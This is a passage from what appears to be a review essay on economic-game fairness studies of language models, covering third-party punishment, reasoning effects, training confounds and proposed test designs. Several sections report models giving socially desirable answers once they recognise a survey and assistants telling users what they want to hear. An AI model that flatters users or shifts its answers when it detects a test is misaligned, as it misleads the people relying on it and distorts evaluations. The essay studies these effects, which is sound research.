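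People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. Adding about three points to the price more than halved a person's odds of punishing. The models' punishment rates jumped when the split changed from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed high through 20:10. The price generally affected their punishment rates less than it affected people's, and GPT-3.5 punished more often when punishment cost more.

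An aversion to having less than others would not produce this jump. With three players, the Fehr–Schmidt formula averages its penalties over the two others. Take an observer with an alpha of 1, who dislikes being behind, and a beta of 0, who doesn't mind being ahead. If the second player gets *x* points, the most this observer should pay to punish is:

(20 − *x*) / 3

The observer would pay up to 1.7 points to punish a 15:15 split, 2 points for 16:14 and 3.3 points for 20:10. It would punish even the equal split because both players have more than its own ten points. The price it would accept rises smoothly as the split becomes more unequal.

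Punishment in this game doesn't make the two players more equal either. If the observer punishes a 16:14 split, the players end up with 0 and 14, so the gap grows from 2 points to 14. Punishing a 20:10 split leaves the gap at 10. A bystander who punishes, whether a person or a model, must have some other reason, such as wanting the offender to suffer for being unfair or following a rule that unfairness deserves punishment.

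Liu and colleagues report both a coefficient and an odds ratio for how much more often each model punished than people did. The odds ratio should equal *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the coefficient.

| Model | Coefficient | Odds ratio, as printed | Odds ratio, from the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3.55 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| o3-mini | 2.46 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.33 | 8.4 | about 91 million |
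| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.80 | 44.9 | 44.7 |

Where people punished half the time, o3-mini's odds ratio of 11.7 would mean that it punished 92 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3's odds ratio of 8.4 and coefficient of 18.33 can't both be right, because an odds ratio of 8.4 corresponds to a coefficient of 2.13. The odds ratio would make DeepSeek-V3 the closest of the four models to people in how often it punished, while the coefficient would make it by far the furthest. Coefficients that large often appear when a subject gives almost the same answer every time, because the estimate then has no natural upper limit. DeepSeek-V3 evidently punished more than people did, but these figures don't show by how much.

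The models' weak response to price is also hard to interpret. A subject that doesn't care about points should ignore what punishment costs, and it is unclear whether losing points matters to a language model. The people also had little at stake, since a point was worth 0.01 yuan and the most expensive punishment cost them roughly one US cent, but they still responded more to price than the models did.

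### Outrage or a rule

Liu and colleagues think something like emotion guides the models' punishment. Their first piece of evidence is that the emotion ratings predict the decisions. Among unequal splits, the correlation between how positive a participant's rating was and how often it punished was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, compared with −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5. All the models except GPT-3.5 also gave more positive ratings after punishing than after accepting, as people did.

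Such a correlation could come from the prompt. One of the five questionnaires measured sensitivity to injustice and another emotional reactivity. A model playing someone with high scores on both might report more anger and punish more only because that suits the character.

The second piece of evidence, an experiment, is stronger. When Liu and colleagues reran the simulated participants without asking about emotions, the participants punished less. In a smaller test, people did too. Asking about emotions multiplied the odds of punishment by more in three of the models than in people. The multiplier was about 2.8 times the human one in DeepSeek-R1, 5.5 times in DeepSeek-V3 and 86 times in GPT-3.5. In o3-mini, it was about the same as in people.

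Liu and colleagues say this result rules out that the models merely inherited a link between emotion and punishment from their training text. They suggest that the decisions may come from an intermediate emotional state rather than a fixed rule. But the experiment changed the prompt, and the training text could also explain how the models responded to the new prompt. Stories and news reports often describe people who get angry about unfair treatment and then act on it. Once a model has written that it feels −60 about a split, that number is part of the text it is continuing, and punishment is the more natural continuation.

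A simpler account is that the models apply a rule, roughly "leave equal splits alone and punish unequal ones", and that a question about feelings prompts them to apply it more often. The rule explains the jump at 16:14, the flat response to greater inequality and much of the insensitivity to price. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may default to a learned rule to punish unfairness, which they compare to a bias towards giving the "correct answer". On this account, an unequal split leads the model to produce both a negative rating and a punishment, so the rating need not cause the punishment.

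Liu and colleagues tested whether asking people any question before the decision would have the same effect. They replaced the emotion rating with simple sums, which participants answered by clicking on the same kind of grid. The sums did not increase punishment. The researchers report this control only for people, so a different question might have had the same effect on the models as the emotion rating.

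Three further versions would help to separate the explanations:

- **An unrelated question.** The model does the sums, or rates its feelings about something other than the split. If it punishes as much as before, its feelings about the split were not responsible.
- **A fairness question.** The model rates how fair the split is, with no mention of emotions. If this raises punishment just as much, the question probably works by drawing attention to unfairness.
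- **An altered rating.** The experimenter changes the model's −60 to +60 before it decides. If it then accepts the split, its decision depends on the number in the text.

The last version has no equivalent in a human experiment, since researchers can't change what a person has just said and have the person believe they said it. A positive result would confirm that the written rating influences the model's decisions, which is a weaker claim than that the model has an emotional state. To test the stronger claim, researchers could look for a representation of anger in the model's internal activity and suppress it, much as Zhang and colleagues altered features linked to generosity. If suppressing it reduced punishment even when nobody asked the model about feelings, the emotional explanation would be much more convincing.

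For now, the rule is the better explanation of what these models did, but it can't fully explain o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Both punished somewhat less as the price rose, which they wouldn't have done if they were following a rule without exceptions.

### The same game in ProSim

Two members of Liu's team also worked on ProSim, a simulated society for studying how language models help and punish. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same splits of 30 units and gave the observer the same ten units. It compared 104 people with 104 simulated participants on each of five models.

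GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o behaved most like people. They left fair splits alone and reliably punished unfair ones, though they punished the most unfair splits more than people did. DeepSeek-V3 often punished unequal splits and largely ignored the price, as it did in *Outraged AI*. Llama 3 (8B) also punished often, but its punishment varied less with the split and the price. Qwen 2.5 (7B) rarely punished. Only some of these models fit the study's general conclusion that language-model agents respond to both unfairness and cost.

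An earlier version of the study, *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (2025), had 54 human participants and ran the models at temperature 1.0, which makes their answers vary. The later version used temperature 0, which makes the answers nearly deterministic. The differences between models were the same in both versions, so random variation in the answers doesn't explain them.

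The two projects produced different results for GPT-3.5. In ProSim it is among the most human-like models, while in *Outraged AI* it is the least human-like and responds to price in the wrong direction. The games are nearly identical, but the prompts describe the characters differently. ProSim used traits such as empathy, moral identity and the Big Five personality dimensions, while *Outraged AI* gave scores for sensitivity to injustice, depression and autistic traits, among others. The projects may also have used different releases of GPT-3.5. If either difference can reverse a model's response to price, that response is weak evidence of a lasting preference.

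### Whether reasoning makes models punish less

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models with and without reasoning in six games, running each game 100 times. In the third-party game, player B gains 30 points by taking from player C, who loses 50, and the model can pay to remove 30 points from B. In the second-party game, the model itself has given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing back, and it can pay to remove 30 points from that partner. The table shows how often each model punished.

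| Models (without / with reasoning) | Model is the victim | Someone else is the victim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 13% / 4% | 98% / 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100% / 74% | 100% / 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 90% / 79% | 95% / 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 92% / 74% | 97% / 100% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off / on | 96% / 57% | 100% / 59% |

The abstract's claim that reasoning models "consistently reduce cooperation and norm enforcement" holds for cooperation, and for punishment when the model is the victim. When someone else is the victim, reasoning went with less punishment in three model families and slightly more in DeepSeek and Claude. The Claude and Qwen rows are the most informative because each compares the same model with reasoning off and on. The other rows compare separate models, which may differ in other ways. Reasoning slightly increased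 third-party punishment in Claude and reduced it in Qwen.

Reasoning often had a large effect on cooperation. In a public goods game, each of four players could keep 100 points or put them into a pool that the experimenters doubled and shared equally. A player who contributes gets back only 50 of its own 100 points, so each player always does better by keeping them, but all four do better if everyone contributes than if no one does. GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time and o1 20 per cent. When Li and Shirado told GPT-4o to reason in 15 steps before choosing, its rate fell to 33 per cent. One of its shorter chains of reasoning ended with a step about maximising self-interest.

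This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that reasoning models came closer to people. The next table gives two of their measures. The first is how strongly the price of punishing affected predictions of whether a participant would punish. A negative number means that a higher price discouraged punishment. The second is how much a model's use of emotion and cost differed overall from people's, with smaller numbers meaning a closer match.

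| | Effect of price | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.286 | – |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | −0.229 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | −0.182 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.091 | 8.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.142 | 19.0 |

The findings are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues measured how closely models resembled people, who often decide that punishment is too expensive. Li and Shirado compared models only with one another. If models without reasoning punish far more than people do, a model that reasons about its own payoff can punish less and resemble people more. If, for example, people punished B 60 per cent of the time in Li and Shirado's game, o1's rate of 59 per cent would be much closer to theirs than GPT-4o's 98 per cent.

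The same concern for one's own payoff would reduce cooperation in the public goods game and make punishment depend more on its price. Li and Shirado could not observe the second effect because their punishment games did not vary the price. Liu and colleagues have only weak evidence that reasoning itself is responsible, because GPT-3.5 and o3-mini are about a year apart and differ in much more than reasoning. None of these studies tested a model released in 2026, so their figures may not hold for current models.

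In Li and Shirado's table, nine of the ten models punished more often for someone else than for themselves, GPT-4o by a wide margin. The other, Gemini 2.0 Flash, punished every time in both games. People did the opposite in the 2014 experiment, and Riedl's chimpanzees retaliated only for themselves. Post-training may teach assistants to stand up for others but not to retaliate on their own behalf. However, the offence against someone else is also worse, because B takes points from C and destroys 20 more, while the selfish partner only fails to return a favour. A fair comparison would use the same theft in both games and change only the victim.

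These games also give a bystander no way to respond to unfairness except punishment. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models a choice of responses in a 15-round public goods game with seven players. Members of a group with sanctions could spend one token to give another member one token or to take three away. They were not bystanders, since they shared in the group's earnings. People in an earlier version of the game punished 1.66 times for every reward. The models' ratios of punishments to rewards ranged from 0.00 for GPT-4o to 0.88 for o3-mini on its highest reasoning setting. By contrast, GPT-4o punished B in 98 per cent of Li and Shirado's runs.

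GPT-4o may have had nobody to punish, because none of its copies contributed little enough to count as free riders. That can't explain the behaviour of o1-mini, whose copies were free riders 69 per cent of the time but still punished only 0.6 times for every reward. A third-party game could offer a similar choice by letting the observer spend its points on compensating the victim instead of punishing the offender. An observer that mainly cared about the victim should often prefer to compensate, since punishment gives the victim nothing.

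## What the models learned before the test

An animal researcher usually knows something about what a subject learned before a test. Warneken and Tomasello knew that people had rewarded their three chimpanzees for handing over objects, so they could account for this. But nobody can list all the text a language model was trained on, and developers publish only part of what they train the model to do afterwards.

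This earlier learning could produce a fair-looking result in at least four ways. The model may recognise the experiment and recall its published outcome. It may continue a familiar story, such as that of an exploited worker. Post-training may have made it fair and helpful. Or it may give the answer it predicts people will approve of.

### Recognising the experiment

When Cook and colleagues asked models to explain their offers, the models often drew on published economics. They warn that a model may end up "acting more like an economics student than a simulated agent". When they questioned Phi 4 further about why it had given money away, it said its choice was closer to human behaviour. This is an odd reason to give money away, and would better suit a prediction of what a person would do.

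In an early study, *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play four games in which each player either cooperates or defects. In a few informal checks, GPT-4 tended to mistake the other games for the most famous of the four, the prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting earns a player more whatever the other does. It made this mistake with a stag hunt, where cooperating earned 10 points if the other player cooperated and 2 if not, while defecting earned 5 and 3 in the same two cases. Cooperating was therefore better if the other player cooperated too. GPT-4 called the game "a classic example of the prisoner's dilemma" and then cooperated anyway. Cook and colleagues cite a later version of the study as showing that advanced models often recognised the game and recalled the correct strategy, but these few examples don't establish that.

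Newer tests measure recall directly. In *EconCausal* (2025), 19 models read a short description of an economics or finance study and tried to identify the paper. Closed models, which users can't download, correctly gave the title, an author and the journal 22.7 per cent of the time on average, and open models did so 0.6 per cent of the time. The dictator game is much more famous than most of these papers, so models probably recognise it more often. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 said it recalled 14 of 180 papers, but never gave a figure close to the size of the main effect.

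The gist of a study might be enough to shape a model's choice, even without the numerical results. The model may also have learned a finding without being able to name the source. Its explanation of a choice doesn't settle whether a study influenced it, because explanations can leave out things that affected the answer, as *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out.

Models mostly behave differently from the people in the published experiments, which suggests they aren't reproducing the results in detail. In the dictator game, people give away about 28 per cent on average and often give nothing, while many models give half. People also punish less when punishing costs more, while some models barely change how much they punish. The models' choices are more consistent with remembering a summary, such as "people prefer fair splits", than with remembering the data.

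Models that learned from the same research can still make different choices. Gemma 3 also appealed to the economics literature, but it offered nothing. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's models mostly cooperated, while Google's Gemini gave more weight to how much time was left. Both companies' models were presumably trained on research about the game, so something else must have made them play differently.

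### Continuing a familiar story

A model can continue a story without knowing any research. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* explains its agents' complaints this way, as coming from personas learned from human writing. That experiment varied the working conditions, which were themselves the story, whereas Lorè and Heydari varied the story and the payoffs separately. They combined four games with five stories, including a summit between heads of state and a meeting between chief executives, and ran each combination 300 times per model.

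When the story was about two friends, GPT-4 cooperated every time in all four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Its explanation for one of these choices was that the friendship mattered beyond this interaction, even though the game was a one-time event. In the other stories, its choices depended much more on the payoffs.

Models can also add facts to a story. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023), GPT-4o mini played a shopper who was offered 40 products at prices from zero to twice the usual price. About 1,000 Americans answered the same kind of question. They bought less as the price rose, but the model's purchases first rose and then fell.

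The model seems to have inferred other details about the shop from the price. When the researchers asked it to fill in missing details, it paired a higher price with a higher past price, more expensive competing products and a longer time before the product expired. These are reasonable guesses about real shops, but the experiment was supposed to change only the price.

The same thing could happen in a fairness test. A researcher who raises a colleague's pay from one credit to three may intend to change nothing else, but the model might infer that the colleague is more senior, has worked harder or is the manager's favourite, and respond to that instead. The coin flip in the workplace experiment ruled out such reasons for the difference in pay.

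### Training for fairness and training for approval

Developers describe some of what they want from post-training. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a new version of the company's guidance on how its models should behave. The guidance's five main values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms. So a model that split money evenly with a stranger might be doing what its developer intended.

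OpenAI's guidance is based on faithfulness to human intent rather than altruism. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that models should pursue autonomously. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises the Model Spec's October version for playing down kindness and love of humanity, and contrasts its rules of action with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

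Written aims are also weak evidence of what training achieved. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the October guidance, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* notes that an earlier version, from February 2025, included the rule "Uphold fairness". Yet GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI released later that year, offered an average of only 7.5 per cent in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum games.

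*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) provides more direct evidence that training can create a preference. All twelve models tested avoided risk to some degree in an investment task, and further training could give a model a chosen attitude to risk. Training may also be able to give a model a chosen attitude to inequality, but Buchanan and Foster did not test this.

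Training might instead teach a model to give answers that people like. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-question personality test, either one question at a time or in batches. GPT-4 scored as more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic when it was given 20 questions at once than when it was given one. Its scores moved by an average of 1.2 standard deviations of human scores.

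GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five of its questions more than 90 per cent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey biased its answers about as much as showing it five questions. Paraphrasing the questions didn't reduce the bias, so memorised wording probably doesn't explain it. Reversing the questions' meaning cut the bias by about half, which suggests that a tendency to agree with everything was at most part of the cause. These models are old, but the larger and newer ones among them showed more bias.

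Cook and colleagues also describe a study by Sharma and others, in which five AI assistants consistently told users what they wanted to hear. Human raters sometimes preferred agreeable answers to correct ones, so training on their ratings could reinforce this behavior.

The dictator games provide some evidence against a simple tendency to please the user. A model with that tendency should give the most when the user receives the money. Llama 4 Maverick did, but the two Mistral Small models gave the user much less than they gave a character in a story.

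### How far prior learning explains the results

| Result | Most plausible effect of prior learning | What this leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Overworked agents lose faith in the system | A familiar story about bad jobs | Why unfair pay, a common grievance in such stories, made little difference |
| Models give up points to hold back a peer | A familiar story about rivals | Why some models did this much more than others |
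| Models split money evenly in the dictator game | A remembered summary, trained fairness or approval | Why Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 usually kept everything |
| Models offer well over half in the ultimatum game | Training to serve others | Why Mistral 7B demanded nearly half when it was the responder |
| Models punish a 16:14 split | A learned rule against unequal splits | Why o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 punished less as the price rose |

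The even splits are the hardest result to interpret because three explanations predict the same choice. Much of the third column may come from differences in training between the models, so it is not evidence of values they acquired without training.

Zhang and colleagues found features that the model may have learned from how people use the words "generous" and "selfish", so altering a model's internal activity doesn't avoid the problem.

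### Whether post-training hides values or creates them

Cook and colleagues say that training on human feedback can obscure a model's "authentic preferences" by rewarding the answers people think it should give. On this view, post-training is a confound (an outside influence that distorts the measurement), so researchers should try to find out what the model would choose without it.

The opposing view is that a model's trained dispositions are its values. If parents teach a child to share, and she grows up to share even when it leaves her worse off, then sharing has become one of her real preferences, and it would be strange to say that her upbringing hides them.

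Under the first view, it is hard to identify the preferences that post-training is supposed to hide. Before post-training, a language model is called a base model, and it can continue text by almost any kind of author. It may divide money generously or selfishly, depending on the opening paragraph it is given.

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted more than 10,000 human decisions in multi-round games, such as bargaining and negotiation. The base models did better by nearly ten to one. This suggests that they are good at imitating people, including people who reciprocate and retaliate, but it is not evidence that they have a single selfish preference.

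The comparison with upbringing has a weakness too. Parents see a child in many situations, including some in which sharing is hard, whereas post-training may reward a model mainly for what it writes. A model that has learned to be fair and one that has learned to write what raters like could then get almost the same scores. The two models would behave differently only where the fair choice is unpopular or where the model expects no one to judge its choice. So although training can create a value, a fair answer in a familiar test doesn't show that it did.

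Whether post-training is a confound depends on what the researcher wants to know. Primatologists worry about training because they want to know what chimpanzees are like without it, and ultimately what evolution produced. An AI agent has no comparable untrained nature. Someone deciding whether to let an agent divide a budget wants to know how it will behave, and its training is part of what causes that behavior.

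Recognition and approval are still confounds for that purpose. An agent that shares only because it recognises the dictator game may not share when it divides a real budget.

### Unfamiliar stories and different payoffs

The simplest way to keep a model from recognizing a test is to change the story but not the payoffs. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes such a check for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which varies how the prompt presents the persona, the instructions and the record of past moves, with 30 runs per condition. Such checks matter because researchers often assume that a model has not seen the test. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared models' predictions with people's in new scenarios.

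Changing the story replaces one set of expectations with another. When Cook and colleagues turned the dictator game into a currency trade, models may have given less because they were playing traders, who rarely give half their money away. Using several unfamiliar stories would help, especially if sharing is normal in some and unusual in others.

Another remedy is to change the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) does this for scientific experiments by changing the facts of a simulated laboratory while keeping the instructions the same, so an agent that relies on the published finding gets the wrong answer. In eight of the ten cases that allowed a verdict, the agents' conclusions followed the new facts. Recent AI agents can evidently rely on what they observe rather than what they may have read, at least in science.

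A fairness game could use the same idea. Suppose a model has 12 tokens, each worth $1 if kept and $3 if given away.

| Tokens given | Model ends with | Other player ends with | What the choice fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12 | $0 | Keeping everything |
| 3 | $9 | $9 | Making the payoffs equal |
| 6 | $6 | $18 | A habit of giving half |
| 12 | $0 | $36 | Making the total as large as possible |

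Each token given costs the model $1 and narrows the gap by $4 until the payoffs are equal. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a player with a beta above 1/4 should give exactly three tokens. In the ordinary dictator game, a habit of giving half and a preference for equality lead to the same choice, but here they don't. A player could still think an equal split of the tokens is fair, so the prompt should state what each player would earn. Economists have studied similar games, but a researcher can keep changing the token values to make recall less useful.

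### Looking at earlier stages of training

Researchers can find out what post-training contributes by running the same game on a model before and after it. Shapira and colleagues found that their result reversed in one-shot textbook games, where the post-trained models predicted people better in all 12 types. These models also did better in the first round of longer games, before the players had any history together. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training pushes models towards normative answers, the ones that theory or social norms recommend.

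This is a concern for fairness research because most of its dictator and ultimatum games are one-shot textbook games, where post-training may have its strongest influence. But predicting what people will do is different from choosing for oneself, so the study doesn't show that post-training makes models more generous.

Base models are also awkward to test because they continue text instead of following instructions. The researcher may have to present the game as an unfinished transcript, and this change of format could affect the result.

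A researcher can test both versions in the same format by comparing the probabilities each gives to every possible answer. Buchanan and Foster show that these probabilities have the same mathematical form as an economic model of choice with some randomness. If a model gives "share" a probability of 80 per cent and "keep" 20 per cent, the odds are 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.4, which in the economic model is the difference in value between sharing and keeping, measured in units of the randomness in the choices. A researcher could track this number through training.

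OLMo 2, one of the models that Cook and colleagues tested, gives about half in the dictator game. Its developer has released training code, data samples and versions from different stages of training, so researchers could look for the stage at which it starts giving that much.

A stricter test of recognition would be to train two small models on the same text, but with everything about fairness experiments removed from one model's copy. If both models shared equally, this would show that models can do so without recalling the experiments.

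Training a model on text filtered to exclude the experiments would be expensive, and traces of them would probably survive in news stories, exam questions and casual references. The filter also could not remove ordinary ideas about sharing without removing a large part of human writing, and a model trained on the rest might not understand the game.

### Telling the model how the experiment works

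Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the design of the experiment instead of hiding it. In their shopping test, they told the models that the price was random, what its range was, and that each customer saw only one price. Errors in the models' predictions of human purchases fell by between 1 per cent and more than 60 per cent. GPT-4o mini's average error in the probability of a purchase fell from 0.53 to 0.40.

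Part of the improvement may instead have come from the new prompt telling the model to be an expert in predicting customers rather than a customer. The researchers also wanted accurate predictions about people, so it didn't matter if the model knew what they were studying.

In a test of the model's own fairness, explaining that the researcher is measuring reactions to unfair pay can let the model work out which answer sounds best. Salecha and colleagues found that naming the personality test was enough to change GPT-4's answers to a single question. A reasonable compromise is to tell the model how the experiment assigns rewards but not why. Saying that rewards are random gives the model less reason to invent an explanation for them, and it doesn't mention fairness.

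### The cucumber test in a computing queue

The capuchin experiment is famous, so an AI version with workers, unequal pay and a chance to refuse is easy to recognise. A less familiar version could use a queue for computer time. An agent has 25 data-analysis jobs to run on a computer that two research groups share. For each job, the scheduling program offers a slot, which the agent can accept or decline. If it declines, the slot expires and the job waits.

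A 10-minute slot replaces the cucumber, and a 30-minute slot replaces the grape. The agent can use extra time to make its analysis more accurate. The prompt says that slot lengths are random and that declining a slot won't affect later offers or the other group. It doesn't mention pay, colleagues or fairness.

| Condition | Agent's offer | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 minutes | The other group got 10 minutes |
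| Other group gets more | 10 minutes | The other group got 30 minutes |
| Unused slot | 10 minutes | The other group got 10 minutes, and a 30-minute slot went unused |
| Agent gets more | 30 minutes | The other group got 10 minutes |

The researcher would also run a version with the same numbers in which two workers receive credits. The researcher could then give each version to separate copies of the model and ask which published experiment it resembles. If many of them named the capuchin study from the queue version, the disguise would have failed. If none did, the study might still have influenced the model.

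If the agent refuses low pay when a co-worker gets more, but accepts short slots of computer time when the other group gets longer ones, its refusals depend on the story. It may have recognised the experiment or taken on the persona of an underpaid worker. It may also treat fairness as relevant to workers but not to computer time. A third story, such as one about two villages sharing a water pump, could help separate these explanations because it is unlike the published experiment but clearly involves people's interests.

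If the agent refuses in both versions of the test, and refuses more often when the other group gets the long slot than when nobody uses it, recognition becomes a much less likely explanation. This would be the best evidence that the agent objects to getting less than others. It wouldn't show where the objection came from, but testing the model at different stages of training might.

Equal refusal rates in "Other group gets more" and "Unused slot" would suggest disappointment. The agent might also be holding out for a longer slot because it thinks declining might affect later offers. The researcher could check this by asking separate copies of the agent to predict the next offer after a refusal.

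Refusals in the "Agent gets more" condition would be more surprising. An agent that dislikes getting less has no reason to refuse a slot longer than the other group's, and refusing it doesn't give the other group any more time. The agent may be following a rule that unequal treatment is wrong, or giving the answer it expects people to approve of. The researcher could tell some copies of the agent that an ethics committee will read their decisions. If those copies refused more often, seeking approval would probably be part of the explanation.

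The agent will most likely accept every slot. Its user needs the analysis, and declining computer time would delay it, so a helpful agent has a good reason to accept even if it objects to the allocation. The researcher could test whether it objects by letting it give up two minutes of a slot to request a review of how the scheduler divides time. If the agent requested more reviews when the other group got the long slot than when nobody did, it would be objecting to the allocation with little delay to its user's analysis.

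## Whether the tests agree, predict conduct and reveal values

A model that doesn't recognise a fairness test can still pass it for reasons unrelated to fairness. To check a test's construct validity, psychologists look at whether it agrees with other measures of the same trait, whether the score stays the same when irrelevant details change, and whether the score predicts what the subject does elsewhere. Ideally, they also try the test on subjects known to have the trait. Researchers have run all these checks on AI systems, but rarely with the fairness tests.

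### Agreement between measures

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, measured altruism in 24 models in three ways. First, each model sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" into "self-interest" and "other-interest". Its score was:

P(positive word → other-interest) + P(negative word → self-interest) − 1

A model that sorted the words at random would score 0 on average, and one that linked every good word with others and every bad word with the self would score 1. Each model then chose between a selfish and a generous option in 17 situations, such as deciding whether a friend should keep $100 or donate it. Finally, it rated itself on 15 statements about altruism.

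| Measure | Average | Range across models | Correlation with choices (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 0.87 | 0.60 to 1.00 | 0.22 (−0.19 to 0.57) |
| Generous choices | 65.6% | 48% to 85% | – |
| Self-rating, rescaled | 77.5% | 45% to 92% | 0.36 (−0.04 to 0.66) |

Neither of the other measures significantly predicted a model's choices. But with only 24 models, the intervals are wide. Both include correlations above 0.5, which would be strong by the standards of psychology, so the study doesn't show that the measures are unrelated to those choices.

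The word-sorting task was unlikely to predict much, because a model can score well just by knowing what the words mean. "Greedy", for example, means self-interested. Of the models tested, 42 per cent scored above 0.9. The human version, the Implicit Association Test, measures how quickly people pair words. Language models have no comparable reaction times, and Andric accepts that the adapted task measures associations between meanings rather than unconscious attitudes.

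Andric also concludes that models overestimate their own altruism, because 77.5 per cent is more than 65.6 per cent. But these percentages are on different scales. The first is an average self-rating of 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, converted so that 1 becomes 0 per cent and 7 becomes 100. It isn't a prediction that the model will choose the generous option 77.5 per cent of the time. The second percentage depends on which situations the researcher includes. In one of them, a friend can wait for help or swim out to a drowning stranger. Advising the friend to wait counts as selfish, though it may be sensible advice.

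A pilot version also had a balanced option, and every model chose it every time. Andric removed it to get answers that differed between models, so the main test shows what models recommend when they can't compromise. Removing it makes sense for a study of altruism, but the balanced option may be the most interesting one for a study of fairness.

Other studies have compared models' self-reports with their behaviour. *The Personality Illusion*, an ICML paper, gave 18 models personality questionnaires and behavioural tasks from psychology. Post-training made the models' self-descriptions more stable and more consistent with one another, but the descriptions rarely predicted behaviour. When they did, the relationship was often the reverse of the one found in people. A questionnaire can evidently give consistent results without being a valid measure of conduct.

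*Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry, 2026) reports a closer comparison by a team at Google. The team turned questionnaire statements into everyday situations, so that the questionnaire and the situations tested the same trait. Each of 25 models advised a user in its own words, and another model classified the advice as supporting or opposing the trait. The models often described themselves as not impulsive, but tended to give impulsive advice.

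The team also asked ten people about each situation. Even when people were almost evenly divided, the models strongly favoured one course of action, though not all the same one. This is modest evidence that models have dispositions of their own, since there was no single human answer for them to copy.

The fairness tests in earlier sections don't agree well with one another either. In separate studies, DeepSeek-R1 kept nearly everything in the dictator game, made altruistic moves about half the time in the simulated city, and always gave up its own points to punish a player who had taken points from someone else. A general concern for equality would not produce all three results. But the studies used different prompts, which may explain some of the disagreement. A researcher could give the same models every test in one format and see whether the models that share most also help and punish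 most.

### What the interface contributes

A score also depends on how the experimenter connects the model to the task. *CheeseBench* varied this for one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on nine rodent tasks drawn as text maps. The model's average success rate was 57 per cent when it was shown only its last move and 27 per cent when it was shown the last ten. It was 52 per cent when the model chose four actions at a time and 20 per cent when it chose sixteen.

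The interface accounts for only part of that range. Four runs that appear to have used the same default settings scored 31, 42, 46 and 47 per cent. With 135 trials per run, chance would seldom produce a gap that wide if the trials were independent. One possible explanation is that an agent that settles on a bad strategy early in a run tends to keep using it. The larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 87 per cent overall, were not tested with these variations and may be less sensitive to them.

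The result of a fairness test can depend on how much history an AI agent sees. In the 2003 cucumber experiment, the capuchins' refusals rose over 25 exchanges in which a partner kept getting grapes. An agent that sees only the latest exchange can't react to repeated unfairness. If a model never refuses in that setup but often refuses when it sees all 25 exchanges, neither result describes the model alone. *CheeseBench* therefore treats its scores as measurements of a model and its interface together.

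### Thousands of runs of four models

*Outraged AI*, the study of punishment by bystanders, used only four models to simulate 4,068 participants. Researchers commit pseudo-replication when they treat repeated measurements of a few subjects as if they came from many. In Brosnan and de Waal's experiment, the sample size was five monkeys, no matter how many times they refused cucumber.

A standard formula estimates how many independent subjects a set of runs is worth:

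effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The effective number of independent runs is N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ), where N is the total number of runs, m is the number per model, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in behaviour that comes from differences between models. Suppose ρ is 0.2. With four models and 1,017 runs each, the effective number is 4,068 / (1 + 1,016 × 0.2), or about 20. Running each model 10,000 times would still give about 20, because the effective number can't exceed the number of models divided by ρ. Adding four more models would double it.

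The calculation applies to claims about language models in general. For a claim about how DeepSeek-V3 answers those prompts, 1,017 runs are plenty. Giving each run a different persona helps only if the model's behaviour varies between personas about as much as people's behaviour varies. When models played the dictator game as 60 invented Americans, the persona had little effect on most models' offers.

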